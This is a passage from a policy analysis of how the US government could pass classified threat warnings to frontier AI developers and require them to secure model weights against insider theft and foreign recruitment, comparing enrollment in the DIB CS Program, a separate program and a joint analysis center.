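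In a **joint analysis center**, an intelligence analyst meets the developer's cleared security officer in a secure room, with no other company present, and shows her the report. Unlike the analyst, she knows that the engineer can copy unfinished models. She checks the access records and finds that he copied one twice last week, at night.

She can now act without exposing the source. She orders a routine access review for the whole training team, and 15 engineers lose permissions they rarely use. The suspect has no particular reason to think he has been singled out. The FBI opens an investigation with better evidence than the intercepted message alone.

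Even here, the warning may be delayed or may not lead to action. The agency may not trust the center with its most sensitive source. Agencies also follow special rules when they share information about Americans, so if the engineer is a citizen, lawyers may have to approve releasing the name. The security officer cannot explain her reasons to a chief executive who lacks a clearance, and the company would struggle to defend firing someone over evidence it cannot produce. The engineer may also be innocent. Intelligence officers sometimes exaggerate their successes to their superiors, and an engineer who trains models may have ordinary reasons to copy one at night.

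The center does best in this case because it lets two people who each have half the facts talk privately. Most of the benefit comes from that conversation, which doesn't require a new institution. An FBI agent could visit the security officer and arrange short-term access to the report. A center could save days, though, because the people would already know each other and a room would be ready.

### Informing companies and setting requirements

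The DIB CS Program only gives its members information. Under section 236.6, membership does not oblige a company to change its systems, so a member may read a warning and do nothing. The department sets its security requirements separately, through contract clauses and now through certification.

A warning program alone cannot make a developer spend money on security. If intelligence agencies concluded that foreign services regularly bribe engineers, the sensible response might be to prevent any single employee from copying a model's weights. One developer might adopt that rule, while another might decide that it slowed research too much.

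OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control. OpenAI's support makes such a requirement politically easier to impose, although a large company can afford to comply with rules that might burden a smaller rival. The memorandum orders agencies to write baseline security practices for AI, but the practices cover only the "national security enterprise", which it defines as government agencies.

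The government could impose a baseline on developers in two main ways:

- **Through contracts.** The Defense Department could make protection of the weights a condition of buying a model. It can probably do much of this under existing procurement law, as it did with certification. The condition would not bind a developer that refused the contract or had lost it.
- **Through a law covering all frontier developers.** Congress would have to define who counts as one and choose an agency to write the standard. The agency would need power to inspect companies and penalize violations, and companies would need a way to appeal.

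The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to require AI developers to adopt security measures. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to order developers to report how they protected their model weights, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Requiring developers to adopt security measures would go much further than requiring reports, and a developer would probably challenge such a requirement in court.

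Any requirement is harder to write when the reasons for it are classified. Agencies normally publish a proposed rule with their reasons and respond to comments. Companies cannot argue sensibly about a threat they are not allowed to read about, and judges may find it hard to tell whether the rule is excessive.

The agency could publish the requirement and keep the intelligence secret. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does something like this for power plants. Its public rule describes in general terms the attackers a plant must be able to resist, and the commission withholds the details. For AI, the public part might require developers to assume that an attacker has recruited one employee with access to the weights. Company representatives with security clearances could see the evidence and object, and the law could let a judge review the evidence privately. This is easier in an industry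 of six companies, because the government could clear somebody at each of them.

### Three options and the legal changes they need

| | Enroll developers in the DIB CS Program | Start a separate program on the same pattern | Build a joint center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take part | Developers with a suitable defense agreement | Any frontier developer that wanted to | Any developer with cleared staff |
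| Legal change | None for developers that qualify, otherwise a new agreement or a change to Part 236 | Possibly none to begin, but a regulation to make it stable and a law for liability protection or mandatory reports | Funding, and probably a law on its powers and its handling of company data |
| What it would do best | Unclassified indicators and help with malware | Indicators and general warnings about recruitment | Specific, highly classified warnings |
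| Main weakness | It protects the department's information rather than the weights | Anonymity fails with so few members | Cost, and a long time to build trust |

Enrollment may be easier than it looks, because it doesn't require a new rule. The department could sign a research agreement on AI security with a developer and send it marked technical documents for the work. The developer would then be a contractor with covered defense information, and it could apply to the program. Under existing rules, the government could also give it written permission to use the program's indicators on its training cluster.

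The arrangement would be rather artificial, because the developer would take on the 72-hour reporting duty for the systems involved and the security controls that come with the documents, mainly to get a list of addresses. The department could instead amend section 236.7 to admit frontier developers directly. But the March 2024 notice behind the eCFR text bases the program on laws about the department's own information and its contractors, so admitting companies with no defense work would probably need new authority from Congress. Under the current policy, the program refers ineligible applicants to other agencies.

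**A separate program** is closest to what the White House has ordered. The memorandum says agencies may offer AI companies, among other things, "technical support similar to that given to Defense Industrial Base partners." It also mentions distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model. Only "willing" companies take part, as the legal publisher Mondaq notes.

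The memorandum lets agencies start, but it depends on money from Congress and gives companies no rights they can enforce. A regulation could offer every developer the same terms, including limits on how the government uses their reports. It should probably define the protected systems as those that hold model weights, whoever the customer is, and let developers use threat indicators in their products. Eligibility should depend on what a company builds, so that a contract dispute does not cut off its warnings.

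Even the supply-chain designation would not necessarily keep Anthropic out of such a program. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argued that the designation applies only to the use of Anthropic's models as a direct part of the department's contracts. He was reassuring customers, but a restriction on what the department buys does not obviously forbid the department from warning the company about a spy.

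**A joint center** would need the most new law. It would hold secrets from several agencies alongside confidential data from rival companies, so Congress would have to decide who controls each and who is liable for a leak. It could start as a small trial, with an agency lending a room in an existing secure building to a few cleared people from two developers. The trial would test whether the meetings produce warnings the companies can use. If the developers mostly received information they already had, as the contractors did in 2011, the government would learn this before paying for a new building.
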